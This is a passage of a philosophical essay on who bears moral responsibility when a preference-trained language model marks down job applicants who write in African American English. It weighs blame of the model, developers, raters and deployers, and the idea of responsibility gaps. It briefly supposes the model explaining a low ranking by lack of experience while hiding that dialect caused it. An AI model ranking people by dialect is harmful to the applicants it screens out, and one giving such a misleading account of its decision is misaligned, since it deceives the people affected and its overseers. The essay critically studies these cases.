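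The case for desires in a deployed model is stronger on other theories. If the company changes the format it wants or adds a job requirement, the model will usually adjust its behavior to produce the ranking requested. That looks like a disposition to bring something about, and it persists after training ends. If training gave one of the model's internal states a function, that function would persist too. The case is therefore weakest on the theory that Arpaly and Schroeder prefer, except perhaps for the theory that requires feelings. This is a difficulty for someone who relies on their account of blame, but one can accept that account and combine it with a different theory of desire.

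It is also unclear what the screening model would desire. It might be approval, carrying out the request, or something nobody has thought to test for.

### Indifference without endorsement

Having some desires is not enough for blame, because the missing concern must also explain what the system did. Altehenger and colleagues borrow a pair of examples from Arpaly and Schroeder. It makes sense to say that the crops failed because the rains did not come, but not that they failed because aliens did not bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, although that would also have saved the crops. The difference is that the rains could easily have come. An absence explains an outcome only if the missing thing would have changed the outcome in a situation not too different from the actual one.

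Tesber passes this test because its programmers could easily have given it a desire not to kill people, or it could have learned one, and then it would have stopped. In the warehouse case, the developer could plausibly have trained the model to care about treating applicants fairly, and the two applicants might then have tied. If so, its lack of that concern would help explain the ranking.

Because the explanation must rationalize the act, a bathroom scale isn't blameworthy for its lack of concern for fairness. It has no desires that could make sense of its readings. If the reward theory is right and the deployed model has no desires, the model's lack of concern isn't blameworthy either.

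None of this requires the model to think that speakers of African American English make worse workers, or to identify with the pattern it learned. Suppose a recruiter has 300 applications for a forklift driving job and skips every letter she finds slow to read. She would sincerely deny that dialect affects how well someone drives a forklift, but she doesn't care enough about the applicants to slow down, and most people would hold that against her. Similarly, a model could reproduce a bias without endorsing it, on any theory of endorsement, and still be blameworthy for letting the bias decide who gets an interview. Someone who denies that the model can be responsible would have to show that it is not the kind of thing that can be indifferent, not merely that it never adopted the bias as its own.

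In practice, it would be hard to distinguish indifference from ignorance. In the story, Tesber detects the man and infers what running him over will achieve. We can't assume anything similar about the screening model, which may not have represented the fact that it was marking someone down for dialect. It might have had some concern for fairness but wrongly estimated that certain wording predicts unreliable work. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabeled the bottle has not shown that she doesn't care about him.

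If the model ranked the applicants equally once someone told it that dialect was irrelevant, ignorance would seem a more likely explanation for its bias, although a model that cared only about following instructions would do the same. A better test would be whether it also stopped marking down an applicant who wrote in Indian English, which nobody had mentioned. If it did, that would be some evidence that it cared about fairness but had lacked the relevant information.

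### Unequal concern and resentment

The complaint about the ranking is that it treated one applicant worse than the other, but a system that cares about nobody is equally indifferent to both. The account in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* (Babic and Johnson King, 2023) fits this complaint better. It holds that fairness depends on a decision-maker's relative concern for people from different groups, not on the outcomes for those groups. A decision-maker shows less concern for one group by requiring a stronger case before acting in favor of its members.

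A standard calculation from decision theory shows how this works. Suppose a decision-maker wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible. It should invite an applicant when

$$p > \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_R}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the applicant is suitable, $c_I$ is how bad the decision-maker considers inviting an unsuitable applicant, and $c_R$ is how bad the decision-maker considers rejecting a suitable one. Let $c_I$ be 1 for everybody. If $c_R$ is 3 for applicants who write standard English, the threshold for that group is 25 percent. If $c_R$ is only 1 for applicants who write African American English, the threshold for that group is 50 percent. If an applicant from each group has a 40 percent chance of being suitable, the one who writes standard English would be invited and the other rejected, because the decision-maker minds wrongly rejecting the second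 applicant less.

Babic and Johnson King connect this to the philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that we feel resentment when someone fails to show us the goodwill we demand, and indignation when someone fails to show it to others. Altehenger and colleagues report that, on Babic and Johnson King's view, some decision-making algorithms can show too little concern for certain groups, and resentment and indignation can then be appropriate. These responses go further than the disapproval that Altehenger and colleagues defend. The view also has a different basis, because Babic and Johnson King think that Arpaly and Schroeder's account does not apply to the algorithms they have in mind. They say that such algorithms can have tendencies to treat some things as mattering, without making judgments in the usual sense.

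The account only partly fits the warehouse case. The second applicant may have ranked lower because the model underestimated how suitable she was, rather than because it applied a high threshold. The model may not have applied a threshold at all. If it produced a list and a recruiter phoned the top ten, the recruiter set the cutoff.

It is also unclear whose concern a threshold shows. If a programmer had typed in the costs of 3 and 1, the applicant would have good reason to resent the programmer, but we would need a further argument to show that she should resent the program. Nobody types such numbers into a preference-trained model. The model learns any unequal weighting, perhaps without anyone's knowledge, so it is somewhat more natural to attribute the weighting to the model. But even if no person intended the weighting, that doesn't establish that the model cares about anyone.

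### Objections to blaming the system

Small children and many animals have desires but seem to lack desires for the morally good. Altehenger and colleagues think the account still doesn't make them blameworthy, because biology prevents a dog or a toddler from having a sophisticated moral desire in any nearby possible world. The lack of that desire therefore doesn't explain the dog's behavior, whereas Tesber's designers could simply have built the desire in. They add that even if the account did imply that toddlers are blameworthy, this would be less troubling than it sounds, because attributability doesn't justify punishment.

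On their first reply, a system is a better candidate for blame the more easily its developers could have given it the missing concern. They don't discuss that this also leaves the developers with less excuse for not having done it. Evidence against the system would therefore often be evidence against its developers as well.

Many people will find the idea of a blameworthy taxi absurd. Altehenger and colleagues reply that it is less strange once it is clear that by blame they mean only negative judgment and disapproval. They also point out that anyone who still rejects the conclusion has to give up either an attractive account of blame or some very influential theories of desire. That is a fair point about Tesber, because the story gives it a goal and knowledge. But someone who doubts that the screening model has a goal of its own can excuse it without giving up the account of blame or the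 theories of desire.

The objection most relevant to preference training is that the system did not choose what it would become. Hakli and Mäkelä argued in 2019 that robots cannot be morally responsible, because engineers design the attitudes that make up a robot's "character" and the robot cannot shed them. They compare robots to people manipulated into having certain goals. A language model did not choose its training text, its raters or the instructions the developer gave them, so it seems to have the same excuse.

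Altehenger and colleagues reply that the best-known arguments from manipulation concern whether someone deserves to suffer for an act, and Altehenger and colleagues don't claim that AI systems ever deserve to. Whether an agent is ruthless is a separate question. Travis might be ruthless because he had a terrible childhood, or because evil neuroscientists tampered with his brain. Either history might make it unfair to punish him, but he would still be just as ruthless. They add that people start life with desires they didn't choose and acquire others by learning, as some machines do, yet can become responsible.

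The reply is convincing about character traits in general, since nobody chooses everything that shapes their character. But it doesn't show that a language model has traits of the relevant kind. If a model does have such traits, the source of a bias makes no difference to whether the model is blameworthy for it. A model that learned from raters not to care about some applicants would be as blameworthy as one that learned this from pretraining text, although the source would still matter a great deal for judging the developer and the raters.

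### Answers from machines, and the comparison with corporations

Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, proposes making some devices answerable by designing them to recognize people's demands for answers and respond to them. He worries that automation leaves people unable to understand what happens to them. In one of his examples, an elderly woman notices her lights dimming and asks her robotic assistant why. She doesn't need a technical account of its software, so it tells her that she sleeps better if night conditions start at seven.

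Altehenger and colleagues cite Tigard as arguing that AI systems can be blameworthy in the answerability sense, but his own claims are more cautious. He says that being truly answerable is tied to distinctly human capacities and that machines do not have reasons as people do. He also finds it implausible that a machine's behavior could express its character, which conflicts with their main thesis. He does defend asking machines for answers, on the grounds that the exchange is valuable to the person asking.

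When Tigard wrote, it seemed strange to demand answers from even the most sophisticated systems, but now anyone can ask a language model why it ranked an applicant low and get a fluent reply. His standard for a good answer is loose, because people sometimes want only an apology or acknowledgment. If you ask a friend why he chews with his mouth open, "Sorry, I have a cold" will do. The rejected applicant needs more than that. If the reply cited her lack of experience when her dialect had lowered her rank, it might satisfy her while hiding the discrimination. Tigard accepts that answerable machines could deceive people and calls for safeguards.

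*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) makes a stronger case for AI responsibility by comparing AI systems with corporations. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy at every level, yet no individual was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Theorists of group agency conclude that the company itself should have been held responsible. List holds that a corporation can be an agent in its own right, with representations of how things are, goals, and the ability to act on both.

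List does not argue that a machine must be responsible whenever no person is. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which nobody is to blame, and that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. An entity also has to meet three conditions:

- It can make judgments about right and wrong and respond appropriately to them.
- It has, or can reasonably get, the information it needs to judge its choices.
- It has enough control to choose between its options.

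Corporations can meet the first condition through compliance departments and ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge their decisions by giving reasons. List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not do the same, but in 2021 he thought that existing systems did not yet qualify. He answers the objection that people build these systems and so must carry all the responsibility by comparing them to parents, who help make their children who they are but are not normally responsible for what those children do as adults. Designers, owners and operators are responsible for their own part in what happens, but their parts together may not account for all the responsibility.

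Current language models come closer to List's first condition. In *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?*, the blogger timfduffy argues that they already weigh moral reasons, often more thoroughly than many people do, and change their minds in response to good arguments. He also thinks they have about as much free will as people, since weights, context and randomness determine what a model does much as genes, environment and randomness determine what a person does. But List requires an agent to respond to its moral judgments as well as make them. The screening model could probably write a good essay on why dialect discrimination is wrong, but that judgment may not have influenced its ranking.

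The comparison with corporations is also weakened by the fact that a company can respond to moral reasons because the people on its ethics committee can, while a language model has no such members. List answers that it only matters whether the company as a whole responds to reasons, not how, and that a machine could do so by some other mechanism. This shows that being made of silicon doesn't rule out responding to reasons, but whether a particular model has such a mechanism is an empirical question. Hakli and Mäkelä accept a parallel between robots and collectives and conclude that neither are morally responsible.

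*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* reaches a conclusion similar to List's by starting from how people already hold one another responsible. Because we can observe only behavior, we in effect test one another's performance, and certain robots could in principle pass that test. A performance test is easier to apply than a theory of desire, but a developer can also more easily train a model to pass it without giving the model whatever the test was meant to detect.

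### What exactly would be to blame

With Travis, it is obvious whom to blame, but "the model" in the warehouse case could mean more than one thing. It could mean the weights, a file the developer can copy onto thousands of machines; the one running copy that read this stack of applications and stopped when it finished; or the character the model presents, such as a polite and fair-minded assistant.

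timfduffy leans toward the running copy. Models keep little or no memory between conversations and can behave quite differently from one to the next, so blaming one copy for what another did seems to him like blaming a person for what a version of himself did in a parallel universe. But he thinks that responsibility does carry over between versions that split only recently and are still very similar. Two copies that read two stacks of warehouse applications under the same prompt would be about as similar as copies can be. By his own reasoning, blame for a bias that they share could extend to both. His proposal makes most sense when one copy has had an unusual history, for example because a user spent an hour talking it into something.

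Blaming the character raises a different problem. *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* notes that some researchers describe language models' outputs as role-play. A model that plays a fair-minded assistant may not be fair, just as an actor can play a bigot without being one. In the warehouse case there was hardly any character to blame, because the company saw only a list. To test whether a role caused the dialect penalty, an investigator could run the same applications under several instructions. If the penalty appeared under all of them, blaming a role would be misleading. If it appeared only when the company told the model to act like a demanding, old-fashioned manager, whoever wrote that instruction would need to account for it.

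That leaves the weights, which seem the natural place to look for a lasting disposition. But on the test for explaining an act by an absence, a lack of concern for fairness explains the ranking only if the thing that lacks the concern could easily have had it. A file with different numbers is a different file, so these exact weights could not have had different dispositions. The same is true of a brain with exactly Travis's connections, but we don't identify Travis with an exact pattern of connections, because he would still be Travis if he learned to care about other people. To blame a model in this way, we would have to think of it as something that stays the same model while its developer retrains it. Developers sometimes release updated weights under the same name, but whether the versions are one agent or a series of similar products is partly up to the developer, who could settle it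 by renaming the next one.

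## The view that developers are responsible, whatever the raters preferred

The developer chooses the raters, writes their instructions, combines their judgments and decides whether to release the model. According to this view, those decisions make the developer responsible for a biased output even if it is exactly what the raters preferred. Similarly, if a school introduces a cruel punishment because most parents favored it in a survey, the school is still responsible for it.

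A developer could reply that it asked other people for their judgments, and that it can be right to respect a judgment one disagrees with. The strength of that reply depends on why the developer asked. Coyne distinguishes three roles raters can have, and finds that developers seldom say which one they intend.

### Why a developer asks raters

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters judge cases the designers don't have time for, and try to answer as the designers would. If the designers think a rater got a case wrong, they have no reason not to overrule her.

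Raters can instead give the designers evidence. Their judgments might be about a matter of fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.

Raters can also have authority, as a kind of "mini-legislature" whose decision gives the developer a reason to act, whether or not the developer agrees with it. Coyne doubts that a single rater could have this authority, but a group might if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to defer to it.

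Suppose investigators trace the warehouse ranking to raters who preferred chatbot answers in standard English to equally good ones in African American English. If the raters were extending the designers' judgment, the developer is as responsible for their ratings as for its own. Either the raters guessed the designers' preferences correctly, in which case the designers were prejudiced too, or they guessed wrong and the designers failed to correct them. The developer also can't excuse itself by saying that the pool of raters happened to be unrepresentative. Coyne points out that raters meant to reproduce the designers' judgments would be expected to resemble the designers.

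If the developer wanted evidence about facts and asked raters which answer was more accurate, their preference for standard English was a mistake. A careless rater is responsible for her false rating, but the developer is responsible for its choice of raters. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. Often only people in a particular social position can foresee how something will harm them, so a pool of raters with no speakers of the dialect was poorly placed to notice the problem.

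If the developer wanted evidence about the community's preferences, the raters may have answered correctly. A rater asked which answer most people would find professional could truthfully report a prejudice she does not share, and she would have done nothing wrong. The developer then trained a model to act on that prejudice. A restaurant owner whose survey shows that customers prefer white waiters has learned something true, but he discriminates if he hires accordingly. The case against the developer is especially strong here, because the fact that people prefer something does not show that a model should favor it.

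The developer's best defense is that a representative panel had the authority to decide the matter. But Coyne does not think such authority has to be unlimited, and a majority that votes to treat a minority's dialect as inferior has arguably exceeded it. The panel in this case also decided only how a chatbot should talk, not who should get a job interview. Its members would be responsible for making a prejudiced decision, and the developer would be responsible for carrying it out. Developers can seldom use this defense anyway, because few data sets come from suitably representative raters.

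Coyne's conclusion is more moderate than the view in this section. He thinks extension tends to leave all the responsibility with the developer, while evidence and authority disperse some of it because they give the developer reasons not to interfere with the ratings. But those reasons don't justify releasing the model, since a developer that respected every rating could still have tested the finished model on job applications and held it back.

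### InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant

Two papers from 2022 show how differently developers have treated raters. OpenAI's researchers wrote that in training InstructGPT they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. In choosing raters, they favored applicants who agreed with them at least 75 percent of the time. Coyne reads this as extension, and on that reading OpenAI could hardly have blamed its raters for a bias. But the researchers also tested how well applicants could recognize sensitive speech, and asked them to rate their own ability to do so for different groups. Those steps make more sense if the raters were supposed to know something the researchers did not.

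At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues let their workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They removed a few people who did very poor work, but did not select for agreement. They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne classes this as evidence, although the researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers on Slack, which made the workers' judgments less independent.

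In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) criticize Anthropic's approach as a refusal to commit to any clear standard of acceptable behavior. They quote a 2021 Anthropic paper. In it, Askell and colleagues proposed that AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, admitted that these criteria are partly subjective, and concluded that whoever deploys such a system has to "take responsibility for the way that alignment is defined". Their description of harmlessness also ruled out discrimination, including "through subtext or bias".

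If a developer leaves a word like "helpful" undefined, the raters' judgments give it a meaning in training. If most raters think of standard English as more helpful, the reward model will tend to score it as more helpful. The developer can truthfully say that it never intended this, but it chose to let the raters decide what the word meant. These papers are several years old, so they are better evidence of how responsibility can be divided than of what either company does now.

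### Responsibility laundering

A developer might describe its raters to the public as independent experts or representatives of society, while choosing people who agree with its staff and overruling them when they don't. Coyne warns that the raters may then seem partly responsible for harmful outputs, although the developer keeps most of the responsibility. He suggests calling this "responsibility laundering", after a similar idea in Rubel, Castro and Pham's *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*.

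In their main example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject. She could do it herself, but she would rather avoid the anger of the people who teach it. She therefore gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows want the subject gone. When colleagues complain, she tells them that it was the committee's decision. In general, according to Rubel and colleagues, someone launders her agency when all of these things are true:

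- She is morally responsible for some area.
- She makes sure that another person, thing or process helps to cause what happens there.
- She presents it, openly or by implication, as neutral, reliable or otherwise fit for the job.
- This hides how much she herself contributed.
- As a result, she fails to account properly for things she is responsible for.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Another chair might know just as well how the committee will vote, but appoint it because she believes departments should govern themselves. She has to account only for appointing the committee, and she can do so truthfully.

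Rubel and colleagues apply the definition to Facebook. In 2017 the news organization ProPublica found that advertisers could target a category of users called "Jew hater", and that Facebook's software suggested further categories to make the audience bigger. Facebook explained that algorithms had created the categories from what users wrote in their profiles, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues think this was no doubt true, but object that it left out Facebook's own decision to sell advertising with as little human checking as possible.

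If the warehouse applicant complained, the developer might tell her that its model reflects the preferences of thousands of people. Whether that launders the developer's responsibility depends on how much control it kept. If it would have thrown out the ratings or replaced the raters had they preferred African American English, it was never really deferring to them. A developer that used a representative panel and published the panel's rules would not be laundering responsibility, but it would still have to explain why it thought a panel should settle the matter.

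### What the raters owe

The rater in the screening case might have been comparing two explanations of how to fix a bicycle tire, and nobody told her that a logistics company would use the resulting model to rank job applicants. Rubel and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had a relevant duty, helped cause the outcome, and had the necessary capacities, including access to the relevant information. The rater lacked that information, so it would be unfair to blame her for the lost interview.

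The rater is still responsible for the rating itself. She should read both answers, try to follow the instructions, and not mark an answer down out of contempt for the people who talk that way. Marking it down for that reason shows ill will, even if the developer later discards her work.

Working conditions can excuse some failures better than others. If the developer pays raters for each comparison, a rater loses money when she stops to think about whether she is being fair. If it drops raters who disagree with its staff, she also risks losing the work by objecting. These conditions are a reasonable excuse for haste, and perhaps for keeping quiet about a bad instruction, but a poor excuse for malice. Raters who can easily raise problems, as they could in OpenAI's chat room, more plausibly ought to do so, while a developer that gives raters no such channel can't fault them for failing to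 warn it. For example, a rater who noticed that an instruction to reward "professional" wording was penalizing a dialect could have asked about it in the chat room.

Coyne thinks many instructions leave raters unsure which question to answer. OpenAI told its raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which might mean by the company's standards, the community's or the rater's own. A rater can't be blamed for applying the wrong standard if nobody told her which was right. One of Coyne's sample questions is whether the system should be able to produce an output at all. Raters can learn something from that wording about the effect of their answer. The question gives them more say and makes them more responsible for how they use it.

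### When an AI model does the rating

If the developer replaces human raters with an AI model, it can no longer blame the raters for biased outputs. Coyne notes that the principles in Constitutional AI are usually specific enough to contain some of the designers' preferences, whereas an instruction such as "avoid harm" contains hardly any. This puts more of the responsibility back on the developer. But the model that applies the principles interprets their wording based on its pretraining text, so the designers don't determine every judgment.

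In its first paper on the method, Anthropic asked the model which of two answers was less harmful and told it to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that being polite is not the same as being harmless, and that these virtues can conflict. If the rating model had learned to associate politeness with standard English, this question could lead it to penalize other dialects, even though nobody at the company wanted that.

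Such a penalty would be comparatively easy to find. The developer could write the same answer in both dialects, have the model compare them, and repeat the test as often as it liked. Lambert estimates that each AI comparison costs less than a cent, so 10,000 would cost less than $100. A developer that chose the principles and the rating model, and could have checked the result this cheaply, has little excuse for missing a bias of this kind.

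In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a group chosen to be representative writes the principles, and the rating model applies the group's judgment instead of the designers'. The members then share responsibility for a prejudiced principle. They would not be responsible if the rating model applied a fair principle unfairly, because only the developer can test for that.

### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

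The deployer is the company that puts a model to use, here the logistics company. *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, describes how people traditionally divide responsibility for a machine. The operator is responsible for what happens if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame. Matthias explains this division in terms of control. The user can learn from the operating manual what the machine will do, and so can decide how to use it.

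This rule is hard to apply to a language model, because no manual can list what the model will do with every request. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* offers a more flexible principle, under which any party with control or influence over the events that led to a harm can be responsible. Several parties can be responsible at once, each for what it could have done.

The developer controlled the training, the tests and the release. It could foresee that companies would use a general-purpose model to sort job applications, though it could not have known about this vacancy. The logistics company chose to rank people with the model, wrote the prompt and decided who would check the list. It also knew that the job involved driving a forklift and very little writing. Someone in its personnel department could have discovered the problem without access to the model's weights by rewriting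 50 cover notes in the other dialect and comparing the rankings.

Blame also depends on what the two companies told each other. If the developer warned customers not to rank applicants with the model, and the logistics company ignored this, most of the blame shifts to the logistics company. It shifts back if the developer put the warning in its terms of service while advertising the model to recruiters. If the logistics company asked about dialect and got a false assurance, the developer is mostly to blame. If neither company thought to test, both were careless, and neither can use the other's carelessness as an excuse.

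Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that people deserve credit for a model's output only if they contributed effort, talent or sacrifice, but carelessness is enough for them to deserve blame. A recruiter who spent ten seconds on a prompt deserves no praise for a good shortlist, but she may deserve blame for a discriminatory one. They also advised people to check outputs before using them, and not to use language models for important decisions yet. Models have improved a lot since they wrote, shortly after the release of GPT-4, but their point about carelessness does not depend on how good the models are.

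A deployer also takes on more responsibility the more judgment it hands over. *From delegation to moral abdication* (Mühlhoff, 2026) classifies uses of language models partly by how much judgment people delegate to them. The logistics company asked the model who was most suitable, and so left it to decide what suitability meant. If the company had asked only for the expiry date of each forklift certificate, a mistake would have been easy to spot.

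Responsibility continues after release. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, want accountability schemes to cover the whole supply chain, pay more attention to monitoring outcomes, and include end users. In the warehouse case, the logistics company can see who gets interviews, which the developer usually can't, but only the developer can correct the model for all its customers. The logistics company should therefore look for patterns and report them, and the developer should act on the reports.

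### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think this search for a responsible party will fail for certain harms. Matthias argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives based on them. A programmer who writes every line of a program can meet this condition. With a machine that learns, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation. In one of his examples, an elevator system that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible for such failures.

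Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whether the designers, the commanding officer or the machine would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally count as a war crime. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's argument that the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its designers can properly be blamed for its actions. Sparrow also argues that the officer, if blamed, would sometimes be blamed for actions he had no control over, and that the machine can't be responsible because nobody can punish it.

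The same argument can be made about the warehouse. Neither the developer nor the logistics company decided to rank the applicant low, and the raters never saw her application. If Keshet is right, the model can't be responsible either. The applicant has then suffered discrimination for which nobody is to blame.

The premise about knowledge is weak when researchers have already documented the bias. By 2025, Elle could cite published findings of dialect bias in reward models. Nobody could have predicted this applicant's exact rank, but people can be at fault without that much foresight. A city that leaves ice on a busy cycle path can be at fault for a fall without knowing in advance who will fall. Suppose tests show that the penalty keeps 5 percent of applicants who write in African American English from getting an interview they would otherwise get, and that 60 such people apply. If the cases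 are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses an interview is $1 - 0.95^{60}$, or about 95 percent.

Matthias considers the appeal to statistics in a footnote and dismisses it. He writes that knowing that 97 percent of elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible. This argument is more plausible for scattered errors than for a bias. The applicant's complaint is that the model treats people like her worse as a rule, and statistical tests can reveal such a pattern. In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without a proper warning about its dangers. He calls this a different point, but it is the most important one when a bias is already known.

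The premise about control has a similar problem. Matthias was most concerned about machines that keep learning while people use them, because the manufacturer can never test the finished product. Developers usually fix a language model's weights before release, so they can test the same model they sell. Matthias is right that engineers can't read what a neural network has learned as they could read a list of rules, but they can find a dialect penalty by testing the network on examples. Developers don't need to control each output to be responsible for it. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is responsible for what it does, even though he can't control it, because he could have kept it on a leash.

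Matthias might answer that society can't do without learning machines and has to accept their errors. That argument has some force for another of his examples, a system that diagnoses lung cancer in regions with no experienced pathologist. It has very little force for the logistics company, which could have shortlisted people by certificate and experience or paid somebody to read the letters.

The argument is stronger for a bias that nobody had reason to suspect. A model might mark down applicants who mention a sport popular with one ethnic group. If the developer had tested for every kind of bias then known, and the logistics company had checked its shortlists sensibly, it would be hard to call either careless. Once someone publishes the finding, later developers can no longer claim they had no reason to suspect the bias. The gap in responsibility for any particular bias tends to close over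 time, although this doesn't help the people harmed before the bias was known.

Rubel and colleagues leave open whether real responsibility gaps exist, but warn that talk of them can itself be a form of laundering. In another of Matthias's examples, a robotic pet learns a new way of running and injures a child. If the manufacturer had never properly tested whether the toy could knock a child over, it would be hiding its own part in the accident by saying that the learning process was too opaque for anyone to foresee the injury.

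### Philosophers who deny the gap or divide it

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that harms caused by AI leave too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged and said it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you should have taken your children to the beach but didn't, your reason for taking them remains, and you ought to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or apologizing. The driver had an obligation to guard against accidents, and now that one has happened, part of the next best thing is to answer to the parents.

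Kiener holds that someone is answerable for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. In the warehouse case, the developer's engineers and testers would qualify, and so would the manager who bought the tool. The raters probably would not, at least for the lost interview, because guarding against unfair hiring was not part of their job. Someone is also not answerable if their mistake would have caused the harm but another mistake caused it first.

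This is a good reply to the claim that the applicant has nobody to turn to. It does not show that anybody is to blame, and Kiener does not say it does. A tester who had done everything right would still owe the applicant an explanation, but could truthfully tell her that he was not at fault. Someone who thinks a serious wrong requires a culprit will find this reply incomplete.

*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* names Tigard, Himmelreich, Königs, List, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp among other philosophers who have challenged or denied the responsibility gap. List would close it by holding the AI system itself responsible.

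Another response is that the responsibility gap is really several problems. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes a classification by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In the warehouse, there would be a culpability gap if nobody had been careless. There would be a gap in moral accountability if the recruiter could not explain the ranking to the applicant, even if someone had been careless. There would be a gap in public accountability if a city government had used the model and its officials could not explain the decision to the public. A gap in active responsibility would exist earlier, while everyone assumed that preventing bias was somebody else's job. Better explanations of the model's behavior might close the two accountability gaps but not the others.

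*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, calling the existing concept defective and proposing to replace it with two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* traces the gaps to how people structure delegation, not to the complexity of the technology. People set a system's goals before any algorithm pursues them, and they can set them badly, as the logistics company did when it asked for "suitability" without defining it.

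### Too many contributors

Even with a simple technology, it can be hard to assign responsibility when many people each contribute a little. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. *Uncovering the gap* argues that the AI responsibility gap comes down to either this problem or the question of whether groups can be responsible.

Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs doubts that holding groups responsible can help here. According to Rigley's (2022) summary in *Responsibility assignment won't solve the moral issues of artificial intelligence*, he argues that the people who build an AI system share only their involvement with a machine, and that they come and go and change roles. He would hold each of them accountable for a part, so a data scientist, for instance, might answer for the underlying bias but not for the whole output.

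His doubt about groups is reasonable if the group consists of the raters, the developer and the logistics company, who may never have heard of one another. It is less convincing for the developer alone, which has managers, a budget and a procedure for approving releases. Dividing the outcome into parts is also difficult. Kiener distinguishes between causing part of an outcome and partly causing it. Two people who each paint half a fence have each caused part of the result. But the applicant lost one interview, and that loss can't be divided into parts, with one assigned to the data scientist. Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman in holding that a person can be fully responsible for something without being solely responsible.

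Groups that vote create a further difficulty. Suppose three managers decide whether to release the model. Under the company's rules, they release it if a majority thinks the tests were thorough and a majority thinks the model passed them.

| Manager | Were the tests thorough? | Did the model pass? | Would release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |

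Each question gets a two-thirds majority, so the company releases the model, although two of the three managers think it shouldn't. Ben and Chloe can both say they were against it, and Ana can say she could not have brought it about alone. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a theorem by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about decisions of this general kind. They use the term "fragmentation" for, roughly, a situation in which different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome. According to the theorem, a procedure that avoids fragmentation and leaves no responsibility gap must be a dictatorship, with one person determining the result.

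A company could give one named executive the final say over releases. Everyone would then know whom to ask, but the company would lose the protection of needing several people to agree. It could also keep the vote and accept some fragmentation of responsibility. In either case, whoever adopted the rule is responsible for adopting it, and could have noticed that it allows a release that most of the managers oppose.

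### Organizations that hand decisions to models

Whether the logistics company is culpable may similarly depend on its structure. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* considers organizations in which AI systems do some of the work that people used to do. The people who remain can still give the organization an understanding of right and wrong. But the organization is culpable for an action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, which requires people to play an appropriate role in producing it. The logistics company meets this condition if a recruiter reviews the ranking and decides whom to call, but it may not if software sends the rejections automatically.

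This need not reward companies for removing people from their decisions, because managers chose to automate the rejections and the company could apply its understanding to that choice. The company would be culpable for setting up a process in which nobody could notice an injustice, even if it was not culpable for each individual injustice. The article itself recommends that organizations put people in the right places so that others can hold them responsible.

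Putting a person in the process isn't enough if the applicant can't reach that person. *Find the Gap* argues that holding people responsible depends on their vulnerability, meaning that the demands and feelings of those they harm can affect them. Machines lack this vulnerability, and people in large organizations often lack it too, because their roles keep them away from anyone they might harm. The rejected applicant may receive an unsigned email from an address that doesn't accept replies. If she reaches someone, the recruiter can point to the software, the developer's support staff can refer her to the recruiter, and either can say that the model is too complex for anyone to explain. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) calls this "mutual deflection". The technology doesn't force a company to work this way. A company could put a recruiter's name and telephone number on every rejection, and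 give that recruiter the time to reread the application and the power to change the result.

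## The view that responsibility for structural injustice is shared

Letting a recruiter overturn a ranking would help one applicant but would not address why the model learned to favor standard English. That preference may have a long history involving many people who did nothing unusual. Suppose teachers taught standard English as the correct way to write, and some of their pupils became raters who found answers written in it a little clearer. The developer hired only raters who passed an English test, because careless ratings had caused trouble before. The logistics company bought the model because its competitors had cut their hiring costs the same way. Job seekers asked chatbots to make their letters sound professional, and recruiters came to expect such letters.

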